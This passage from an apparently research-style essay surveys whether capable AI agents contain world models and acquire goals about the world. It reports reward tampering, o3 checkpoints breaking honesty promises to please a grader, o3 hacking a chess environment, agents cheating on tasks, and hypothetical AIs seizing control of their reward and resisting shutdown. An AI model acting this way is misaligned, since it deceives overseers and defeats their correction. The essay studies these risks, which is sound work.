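Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) also published the result under the title *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is more exact than "need". The theorem shows that an agent's choices encode the transition probabilities, but not that the agent consults a model when it chooses. An enormous table that listed the right choice for every question would contain a model in this sense, even though it made no predictions. Nobody could build such a table for a complex environment, so real agents probably use something more compact, though the theorem doesn't establish what.

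Richens and colleagues also describe a version for agents with mistaken beliefs. If an agent chooses nearly as well as it can *according to its own model*, an investigator can use the same questions to recover that model, including its mistakes. They hope supervisors could use extracted models to check the plans of agents that understand an environment better than people do. But the investigator has to ask about particular states. The warehouse engineers wouldn't ask about plastic wrap if they had never thought of it, and if the system's concepts were unlike theirs, they would first have to translate the question.

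### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never act at random and always see the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that can act at random needs less knowledge to meet the standard. If the standard allowed a failure rate of 0.5, the agent could toss a coin to choose between the buttons every time, so Cifuentes requires a failure rate below 0.5. The error bound is also looser. For a true probability of 0.5 and a δ of 0.04, it is 0.181 at depth 51 and 0.076 at depth 201.

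Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough for agents that don't randomise. The investigator could ask whether the agent would rather aim for several vent openings in a row or a single failure. If the vent opens 70% of the time, three openings in a row (34%) are likelier than one failure (30%), but four in a row (24%) are not. If a perfect agent changed its answer between three and four, the investigator could conclude that the vent's probability of opening was between about 68% and 72%.

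The result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent doesn't need to steer, because the goals have no deadline and wandering at random will eventually bring it back to the lever, which it will then pull. It may never find out that it succeeded. It only has to choose the right button at the start, and which button is right depends on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

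Cifuentes's result also depends on defining goals over the real states of the environment, even when the agent can't see them. If the goals were about observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the environment at all. For example, when every state produces the same observation, nothing the agent does can change what it sees, so any behaviour is optimal. Likewise, a warehouse system whose goal is about its observations could achieve it perfectly without learning that the sealed cartons are wet.

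The theorem can't show that competence leads to goals about the state of the environment, because it assumes such goals from the start, and the investigator supplies them.

### The environment can be a bounded task

The theorem does not require the environment to be the real world. It could be a simulated warehouse, and a general agent would then contain a model of the simulator. It could also be a simplified proof checker with a finite number of states and a way to undo each step. Every transition in the checker is deterministic, so P(1 − P) and the error bound are both zero. An agent that could reach any target in the checker would therefore have to contain an exact model of its rules.

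The theorem is therefore compatible with the claim that capable systems need only task goals, which places no limit on what those systems know. It even gives designers a reason to prefer bounded tasks. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be reliably competent over long goals only where it can learn an accurate model. A simulator is much easier to model completely than a real environment, which is complex, unpredictable and only partly visible. Agents in real environments will therefore have to keep learning.

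An agent may need to know only some parts of a large environment well. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, and isn't optimal, it will fall short of any given standard on some sufficiently long goal. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time. An agent that runs errands on the web may depend heavily on a few steps, such as logging in or submitting a form. If it models those steps accurately, it can succeed even when its model of things it never relies on is completely wrong.

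Their test requires the tester to supply the true probability, so it can confirm that an agent understands a login page, but not that the agent understands something its testers don't.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues separately treat *myopic agents*, whose scores depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Theorem 2 states that even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, so an estimate of a probability based on those choices could be wrong by as much as 1.

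The proof uses a world in which every action has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so an agent's choices can't rule out any set of probabilities for those effects. In a world where actions matter, a myopic agent still has to know which action is most likely to produce each result. But that ranking isn't a predictive model, because it doesn't include how likely each result is. The agent will prefer lever A to lever B whether they open the vent 90% and 10% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time.

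This helps defenders of task goals because it shows that a system can do some jobs perfectly without encoding how its environment behaves. An example could be a program that looks at each carton and sends it to a shelf or a drying room, but only if its score depends solely on where that carton goes next.

But much of the work people want from advanced AI takes many steps. Playing Go, finding a long proof and running the vents through a wet week all require a system to anticipate the results of its actions. People can sometimes divide such work into one-step decisions, but then they have to know how the steps fit together. And although the theorem shows that a myopic agent doesn't need a model, the agent may still learn one, as Othello-GPT did when it learned to track the board.

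### Predicting orbits without gravity

Othello-GPT may be a favourable case. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) gives examples of networks that predict extremely well without learning the structure behind what they predict. In one example, a network trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Johannes Kepler did something similar when he accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems.

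To test whether the network had taken the same step, Vafa and colleagues gave it a few correct values of the gravitational force on the planets and trained it to predict the rest. A network that already used Newton's law should have needed only a few examples, but this one did badly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is a mass. When they repeated the search on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

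They found something similar in Othello. Their networks nearly always proposed legal moves. But when they trained one to reproduce the whole board, it often got some discs wrong while still getting the list of legal moves right. It had kept enough of the board to do its original task, much as MuZero's hidden state may keep only what affects play. Still, learning to predict moves had taught the networks a good deal. A transformer with that training could tell which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without it.

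Three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly on a small version of the force test. They had certainly encountered Newton's law in their training, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so they may not have recognised the problem. The models date from 2025, and current ones might do better.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the orbit network's failure to its design. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't reliably work out the distances that gravity depends on. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary numbers instead, and added a little noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past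 positions they were given.

| Past positions visible | How well a linear formula can read off the force (R²) | How well it can read off the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks given only a short stretch of the past computed something very close to Newton's forces, while those given a longer stretch fitted Kepler's ellipses and predicted more accurately. Training a network to predict as well as possible could therefore lead it away from the underlying law. However, information can be readable from a network even if the network doesn't use it, a weakness of these measurements that Vafa and colleagues had tried to avoid.

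None of this contradicts Theorem 1, partly because "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu finds that people use the term for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator. Richens and colleagues use it for a set of probabilities that predict the next state, and by that standard the orbit network has an excellent model of undisturbed orbits. But the network lacks what Vafa and colleagues mean by the term, which is a description of states and laws that also helps with new problems.

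The orbit network also never acts. A spacecraft that fires its engine leaves the ellipse it was following, and a pilot who could only continue old curves would get lost. An agent with goals that take many steps has to predict the results of its own actions, so it has more reason to learn about forces. But it could still meet the theorem's standard with a long list of correct probabilities and no general law.

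Such a list may stop working when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one to conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. A warehouse system might know that cold walls and damp cartons tend to occur together without knowing whether one causes the other. That could be enough to pursue any goal in the warehouse as it is, but not to predict the effect of insulating the walls.

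## Whether scale and training turn world knowledge into goals about the world

A warehouse system that could predict the effect of insulating the walls might still have no interest in whether anyone insulated them. Arguments that capable systems will end up with goals about the world often merge three claims:

1. *Knowledge.* The system has a model of the world beyond its task.
2. *Planning.* It uses that model to choose what to do.
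3. *Wanting.* It values some state of the world for its own sake, whether or not that state helps it score well.

Suppose the system's goal is a low reading on its humidity sensor, and it has learned that staff prop the loading door open on hot afternoons. It might run the dehumidifiers early, or message the manager and ask for the door to stay shut. Both plans use its knowledge of people, but its only goal is still a low reading. The third claim would be true only if the system had goals about the door, the staff or the cartons that applied even when these made no difference to the sensor.

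The theorems about world models concern only the first claim. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*. If he is right, a system could know a great deal about the world and have winning at chess as its only goal, or it could have goals about the world. Knowledge alone doesn't determine which goals a system has, so people who expect AI systems to have goals about the world have looked for other causes, mainly long tasks, commercial competition and accidents of training.

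### Long tasks and closed loops

Long tasks give a system reasons to plan beyond the task. Suppose something outside a job, such as a full disk, has a 1% chance of ruining each step. An agent will finish a 10-step job about 90% of the time and a 200-step job about 13% of the time. If it can halve the risk by looking after the machine, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on the short job and by 23 on the long one. Training that rewards finished jobs will therefore encourage looking after the machine much more strongly when the jobs are long. Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, makes the general claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation.

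A goal that sounds limited can also leave a system with endless work. A commenter on *Using computers to find a cure* pointed out that the AI that uses outside resources to find a proof could never be perfectly certain its proof was correct, because the hardware that checked it might be faulty. The AI could therefore always find more to do, such as building spare hardware or running physics experiments. All of this would serve the proof, so the AI would be planning in the world without having any goal beyond the proof.

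In the same 2013 comment thread, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked about AIs that make their own models and optimise over them in a closed loop. Dai wanted to know whether the essay's author assumed that nobody would be tempted to build one, or that it could never compete with an AI whose models people build by hand and inspect. The author had compared a powerful optimiser to a lathe, and Dai replied that a lathe can hurt only its operator, while an optimiser could take over the world, if only by winning economically. The author answered that closed-loop systems would come "awfully late", and used the comparison with the selfish child to argue that they would add no new ability. The author also thought that nobody knew how such a system could represent itself in its own model without wireheading or destroying itself.

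This answer is only about ability, though, and a closed loop can be faster than a tool even if it solves nothing the tool couldn't. A manager who takes two minutes to approve each vent setting can approve 240 in an eight-hour day. A system that takes one second per setting can make the same 240 in four minutes. People already build systems with closed loops. The V-JEPA 2 robot looks again after every move, and language-model agents write code, run it, read the errors and try again without waiting for approval.

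Competition of this kind favours systems that plan well, but it gives much less reason to believe the third claim, because a customer who pays for finished work gets the same value from a system whose goals end with the job. But for an ongoing job, such as monitoring a warehouse that nobody will check all winter, the owner would pay more for a system that treats a leak as a problem even when the sensor misses it. So there is commercial demand for systems with goals about the world, but a buyer would struggle to tell one from a system that had only behaved well during the trial period.

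### Goals that training picks by accident

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. The best-known examples come from experiments that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how they trained agents on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, where an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but the intended goal doesn't.

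A second game is more relevant to whether systems that plan also come to want things. Agents needed keys to open chests. They trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they still collected all the keys, although half were useless. They seemed to value keys for their own sake, though keys had been useful only for opening chests.

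An agent that can't play competently in unfamiliar levels would also score badly, so researchers have to rule out that explanation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does so by also scoring agents on the suspected accidental goal, which the researchers never used in training. In its version of the key game, the test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys probably overvalues keys. The results suggest that the failing agents were still competent but had the wrong goal.

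These agents' accidental goals were still about the game, however. Training can only produce a goal that the system can represent and that correlated with reward, which in CoinRun limits the goals to ones about walls, coins and directions. The experiments show that training can replace one task goal with another, but not that it can replace a task goal with a goal about the world. A language-model agent trained on real computers could acquire goals about many more things, including files, users, developers and the program that grades its work.

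Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history shapes its goals. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, often with a different goal. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

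Nothing in training had required consistent choices between objects. To see whether the agents made them anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a cross scores 2 and a ring scores 1, for example, the agent should choose the cross about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents had something like a stable ranking of objects, including objects they had never encountered in training.

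The agents also kept preferences from the first stage after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal lacked. If both goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Swapping the two stages could therefore change what the agents ended up preferring.

Language models also go through several stages of training, so this is a reason to suspect that later stages add to earlier goals instead of replacing them. It is weak evidence about large models, because the agents were small image-reading networks whose "preferences" amounted to a ranking of things to walk towards. A model with only a few parameters could predict those preferences fairly well from the agents' training histories, so developers may be able to forecast some of these accidents.

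### Whether training can aim at the world

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI ruin* that there is no known way to use loss functions, sensory inputs and rewards to make something inside a system point at particular things in its environment. This at first seems to help defenders of task goals. He thinks that current training, to the extent that it works at all, works for fairly shallow functions of sense data and reward. On this view, engineers who reward low humidity readings might get a system that aims at low readings, but they have no method to get one that aims at dry cartons.

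However, Yudkowsky is describing a lack of control, and he allows that a system might end up with a goal about the environment by accident. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people only for passing on their genes, yet people don't explicitly pursue that aim, and many use contraception. Human goals ended up at least partly about the world, but they differ from what selection favoured.

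He expects danger either way. If a very powerful system pursued its reward signal, its best plan might be to take permanent control of whatever produces the signal and kill anyone who could interfere. If it accidentally ended up with a goal about something in the world, there would be no reason to expect that thing to be good for people. He also argues that training corrects beliefs much better than goals, because false beliefs lead to bad predictions, which reduce the system's reward, while a wrong goal can still earn full reward in every training example. CoinRun fits this account well, because an agent that misjudged a jump did worse in training, while an agent whose goal was to reach the right-hand wall did not.

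Language models that edit the right file on request are some evidence against the claim about pointing, since their behaviour depends on a particular thing in their environment. But if their training rewarded edits that passed a set of tests, they may have learned to aim at passing tests, and we can't tell from ordinary use whether they aim at that or at changing the file as requested.

In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, the AI researcher Alex Turner also doubted that rewards can specify what people want. He imagined a function that gives each camera image the grade a wise person would give it after long thought. The people dying in an image could be real or edited in, and the function would give the image the same grade either way, so the grade alone doesn't determine what the agent will try to bring about. A summary in the comments gives a simpler example. Rewarding an agent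 for seeing blue might lead it to gather the blue blocks in a room if it can only move blocks. If it also has a brush and blue paint, the same reward encourages painting.

Turner suspected that if a far-sighted agent sees only part of the world, there may be no reward function over single observations that makes the policy people want optimal. The argument doesn't apply if the agent sees everything or if people grade whole stretches of behaviour, though people can misjudge those stretches too if they see only part of what happened.

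Turner has since rejected the essay's assumption that a reward function specifies a goal. On Turner's later view, reward is more like a tool that gradually reshapes the system's internal workings, and what the resulting system pursues is a separate question. The drug search has its formula written into it, so its objective is known, but a trained network has no such line of code. This matters for the case for task goals because developers can compute a network's reward entirely from a bounded task and still not know that the network has a task goal.

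### Whether capable systems will hold fixed goals

Some people doubt that general systems will have the kind of goal these arguments assume. The essay *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022) uses "wrapper-mind" for a system built around a fixed goal that nothing it learns can change. People, by contrast, come to love things they once knew nothing about, and they have crises of faith and recover from them. In nostalgebraist's view, caring about a thing means caring about something in your model of the world, and that model has to be open to revision.

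Turner agreed in the comments, and thought wrapper-minds were extremely unlikely to ever exist. Turner said researchers had never observed a trained network with a single goal that was active in every context. Vladimir Nesov replied that systems without fixed goals might still build systems that have them, because a system with a fixed goal would be the most efficient way to manage a universe's worth of resources. A third commenter pointed out that very few changeable goals change the way human goals do. For example, a machine that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus in a hat, then switches to staples for good, would also count as having a changeable goal.

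These doubts are reasonable, but they concern how permanent and unified a system's goals will be. A parent's love for a child may change over the years and still be about the child. A system could likewise have shifting, conflicting goals that are all about the world.

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of being goal-directed. In a *clean* system, one component holds the goal and another works out how to achieve it, so changing the goal would redirect the second component. In a *messy* system, behaviour comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, with no clear line between the system's goals and its abilities. Carlsmith places humans somewhere between the two.

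Explicit reasoning about means and ends helps a system handle many unfamiliar tasks, and Carlsmith regards this as one of the strongest reasons to expect AI systems to reason this way. But good habits are useful when a system has to work fast in a narrow range of situations. For example, a bond trader with the right instincts will often outperform one who reasons through every trade, although those instincts might fail in a different market.

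Messiness could also make hidden goals hurt a system's performance. Carlsmith compares two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob hates the work but wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do better, because Bob's horror at the work will slow him down. If AI systems mix motives and abilities in the same way, training might favour systems that like the task over systems that do it for some other goal. Many people do excellent work purely for money, though, so this effect may be small.

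### What trained language models pursue

A language-model agent could be trying to do the task as its user described it, to get a good score, or to achieve something beyond both. Researchers have begun to test for these possibilities.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent in simple grid worlds. The agent always succeeded when it had to pick up a key and unlock a door to reach its goal. But objects that looked like goals also influenced its behaviour when they had no use or reward. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions didn't always override this association. This resembles the key-and-chest result, except that the association probably came from human writing rather than from rewards for collecting keys.

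In a larger study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether training makes models follow the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. They studied checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, from a run that OpenAI used to improve the abilities of its o3 model. The run included no safety training. A model whose goal is to please the grader will act identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to create situations in which the two would act differently.

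They did this by training two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents to change what each believed. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Both copies then worked on a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

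| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so even the early difference is unlikely to be chance. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred completion. More training therefore made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader wanted, rather than simply making it less honest.

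The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion, so it may already have assumed that the grader does. The absolute rates call for some caution, because both sets of documents lowered the rate at which the early checkpoint broke its promise. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies keep more promises.

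Højmark and colleagues found the same trend on harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over other people's as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

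In some transcripts, the model reasons this way explicitly. In one, which the researchers chose because it was striking, a user asks for an odd number, a block of data reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number. But some cases can't be found from the stated reasoning alone. On tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any mention of a grader.

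These results are good evidence for the second claim, because the late checkpoint uses its beliefs about a process outside its task to decide what to do. They also show that giving a system a task and a score doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the task. They leave the third claim open, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid being changed or to gain influence later. In the second case, its real goal would be about the world beyond the grader, but the experiment would produce the same results. The findings also come from checkpoints without safety training, so they don't establish how strongly released models follow their graders.

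### Telling which goal a system has

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measurement can objectively establish what goals a system has. One common approach attributes a goal to a system if assuming that it pursues the goal predicts its behaviour well. But many goals can fit the same behaviour. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese may want to eat that particular piece, to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another mouse, and adding a condition to any of these goals produces another candidate. Even wandering at random would be a perfect strategy if the goal were to reach a black hole that would swallow the mouse whichever way it turned.

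Looking inside the system brings different problems, because two systems could pursue the same goal with completely different machinery. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system, as Putnam argued the meaning of "water" depends on things outside the speaker. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any internal state that distinguishes cheese from other yellow things.

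Rajcic and Søgaard tested the internal approach by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. That seems too strong, because they gave the classifier only raw weights, which can look very different in networks that do the same thing, and no information about how the networks behaved. Anyone who ran the networks on examples from both tasks could probably have told many of them apart. The result is a good reason to distrust simple probes, but much weaker evidence that networks don't encode goals.

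Carlsmith describes an even more cautious position, which is to say that a model reliably gets high reward in training without predicting anything else about it. Most arguments about AI risk also depend on the model acting competently towards the same end in new situations. Carlsmith lists confusion about goals among the most likely ways those arguments could be substantially mistaken.

Still, people usually need to know how a system will behave, such as whether it will keep the cartons dry when the sensor fails. An intervention can answer that without identifying the system's one true goal, even if many descriptions of the goal still fit the evidence. If you replace the cheese with yellow wax and the mouse goes for the wax, it wasn't following anything specific to cheese. The documents about graders are a similar intervention on a system's beliefs. Researchers could also intervene inside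 a system, as they did when they edited Othello-GPT's record of the board. If changing one internal state redirected a system's plans across many unrelated tasks, that would be strong evidence that the state works as a goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to separate systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise them.

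Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch how systems behave over time in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the systems want. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

An intervention might separate a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means. Researchers could convince the model that nobody will see its grade or use it for training. A model that wanted approval only to avoid modification would then have no reason to seek it, while one that wanted approval for its own sake would still seek it. But the test works only if the model believes the researchers. Højmark and colleagues studied models that read about a grader's preference in the prompt, and found one that recognised the test and sided with the user, reasoning that graders would reward this.

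## Whether task goals are safer

Developers who can't tell which goal a system has may still be able to limit what it can plan. For example, the drug search's model contains no hospitals or governments, so the optimiser can't plan to control them, whatever its goal. The drug search meets the four conditions this argument depends on, but many of today's AI agents don't.

### The conditions for confinement

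1. The system evaluates candidates only inside the task model.
2. The model leaves out the system and its surroundings, such as the computer it runs on and the people who use its answers.
3. Nothing in training rewards effects outside the model.
4. People examine the output before they use it.

Suppose the chemists replace the simulated cells with a robot that tests each compound on real ones. Every candidate now has an effect in the laboratory before anyone has looked at it. If a compound stains dead cells in a way that makes them register as healthy on the robot's camera, it will score highly. The optimiser can find such a compound by trial and error, without any information about the camera.

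If the chemists instead add the laboratory's computers and staff to the simulation, the optimiser can consider plans that involve them, including plans to keep itself running. *Using computers to find a cure* points out that an AI can't predict the consequences of damage to its own hardware unless it represents that hardware as part of the world. Leaving the hardware out makes a program that only returns answers safer, because the program can't plan to defend itself. The same omission would be hazardous in a robot, which might drill through its own power cable.

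Rewarding a system for real results can teach it to influence people's decisions. For example, the warehouse system might write memos recommending vent settings, and its developers might reward it for how much of the stock ends up dry. A frank memo proposes settings that would dry 90% of the cartons and mentions the electricity bill, so managers approve it 60% of the time. A reassuring memo proposes settings that would dry 80% and leaves out the bill, and managers approve it 90% of the time. If the stock stays damp whenever they refuse, the frank memo dries 54% of the cartons on average and the reassuring one 72%, so training would favour the reassuring memo. If the developers scored the settings only in the simulation, the wording would not affect the reward, and training would favour the settings that dry more cartons.

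The examination catches unintentional mistakes that the other three conditions don't address, such as a simulation that leaves out plastic wrap. It also works better when those conditions hold, because the search then won't have selected candidates for their effect on the examiner. A strong search will still favour candidates that benefit from the model's errors.

Even a system that meets all four conditions can help someone who wants to do harm. For example, a chemist could ask the same optimiser for a poison. In the 2013 discussion, Wei Dai asked whether everyone with access to a powerful optimiser would be as careful as the essay's author assumed. The author answered that avoiding the dangerous way of using an optimiser doesn't take much care, because it is also more work and few people would choose it.

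That was reasonable to think in 2013, when giving a program a model of the whole world would have taken enormous effort. A developer can now start with a language model that already knows about computers, users and tests, and has to do extra work to confine it. For many tasks, the bounded model is therefore no longer both the safe option and the convenient one.

### The AI that couldn't stop

The AI from the same discussion that uses outside resources to prove a theorem breaks the second condition. One commenter turned this example into a film plot in which the AI conquers the planet and makes people build microprocessors. It is about to kill the hero when he realises what its goal is, proves the theorem with pen and paper and shows it the proof. The AI then prints the result and halts.

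Another commenter replied that it wouldn't halt, because it could never be certain of the proof. Faulty hardware might have introduced a mistake even into the design of its proof checker.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much the safety of a task goal depends on what the goal leaves out. Suppose an AI checks a proof once, leaving a one-in-a-million chance of error, and a second independent check would reduce that to one in a trillion. The second check raises the probability of success by about a millionth, and a third would raise it by about a trillionth. An AI that values only success would build a factory to gain that trillionth. If it also counted the resources used by each check as a loss equal to a billionth of the proof's value, it would run the second check and skip the third.

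Designers could make the AI stop by penalizing effort. This is easy for computing time but much harder for everything else the AI might use up or break, because designers would have to specify how much all of it is worth, which is work they were supposed to avoid by giving the AI a short goal about a theorem.

Halting might not end the danger either. The AI would probably have built machines to help it, and it would have no reason to design them to stop when it did. One commenter imagined machines instructed to rebuild the AI if anything destroyed it. The rebuilt AI wouldn't know about the proof, so it would start the war again.

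The essay predicted that the AI would tamper with the checker instead. To choose a plan, the AI has to predict its result. It can easily describe a checker that reads "valid", but it can't describe the proof in advance, since that would mean already having it. So a plan to tamper with the checker would be much easier to evaluate than a plan to build more computers and use them to search for a proof.

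These replies describe different goals. An AI whose goal is a correct proof keeps checking the proof. An AI whose goal is to get a certain reading from a machine tampers with the machine, and may then guard it for as long as the reading matters.

The proposed remedy was to restrict what the program models. A program that searches through possible proofs in Lean can stop as soon as the checker accepts one, because nothing in its model represents faulty hardware. A fault would give it a wrong answer. People then have to resolve any doubts about the result. After Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians ran several more checkers on other computers, much as the AI in the story would have done, but they stopped once they were satisfied. The restricted program also can't get more computing power when it needs it, so it may never find the proof.

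### Whether a learner can tell the outcome from the signal

An agent that learns from rewards doesn't start with a written goal, so it has to work out what the rewards are for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent will reach the wrong conclusion.

They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and the agent receives it as a reward. Two explanations fit the agent's past rewards equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, so the agent will reject the first explanation and try to control what the camera sees. The agents that Ring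 and Orseau gave a delusion box had goals about their observations from the start, whereas this one arrives at such a goal by good scientific reasoning.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains why this might be fatal. Like the theorem prover, the agent could always do a little more, in this case to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, so it would compete with people for all the energy on Earth.

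In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
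4. Experiments are cheap.
5. Some plan for taking control of the reward would work, and the agent can find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat the people who try to stop it.

A small calculation shows how the middle assumptions interact. Say the agent normally averages a reward of 0.6, would get 1 at every step if it controlled the camera, and loses one step's reward by running the experiment. If it gives the camera explanation a probability of *p* and cares about the next *T* steps, the experiment is worthwhile when

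*p* × 0.4 × *T* > 0.6

| Probability of the camera explanation | Steps the agent must care about |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 3 |
| 10% | more than 15 |
| One in a billion | more than 1.5 billion |

An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would need to give the camera explanation a probability above 30%. Cohen accepts that the argument fails for sufficiently myopic agents, because experiments take up too much of the time they care about. He has also designed an agent that breaks the second assumption, but doubts anyone would build one like it by accident.

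Chess is the most important exception for task goals. Cohen thinks that, for a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates its games, and the program could hardly test that theory through its chess moves. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a properly confined task goal. But Cohen adds that an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of computers and cameras can represent the second theory with almost no added complexity. A language model playing chess on a computer it can control is in this position. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model had to beat a much stronger chess program and hacked the environment in 88% of its runs.

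One interviewer asked whether designers could teach the agent that paper in front of the camera doesn't count, perhaps by pressing a button to cancel any reward it got that way. Cohen replied that the camera explanation would still work with a small change, which is that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He thought it was worth investigating whether enough changes like this would make the explanation too complicated for the agent to give it much weight.

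The other interviewer suggested that the agent might take a shortcut and rewrite its own memory. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut the agent down, so it would still have to secure the computer against them.

Another objection is Turner's point that training a system on a reward doesn't necessarily make it want that reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, the agent must treat some of its observations as evidence of what it should be trying to achieve, and it can interfere with those observations whether or not anyone calls them reward.

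This reply is good, but the experiment refutes the box explanation only if the agent takes whatever number reaches it as its true reward. An agent could instead treat the number as fallible evidence of what its designers want, and conclude from the experiment that it had blocked the camera. A system that has read a great deal about cameras and designers could probably represent that conclusion. It is much less clear whether training would make the system act on it, and the experiments on o3 are not encouraging, because its checkpoints increasingly followed the grader.

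### How often agents cheat

No agent has built defenses around its reward, but agents often cheat in smaller ways. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results from a test of agents on ordinary tasks. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the full range of these rates.

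| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
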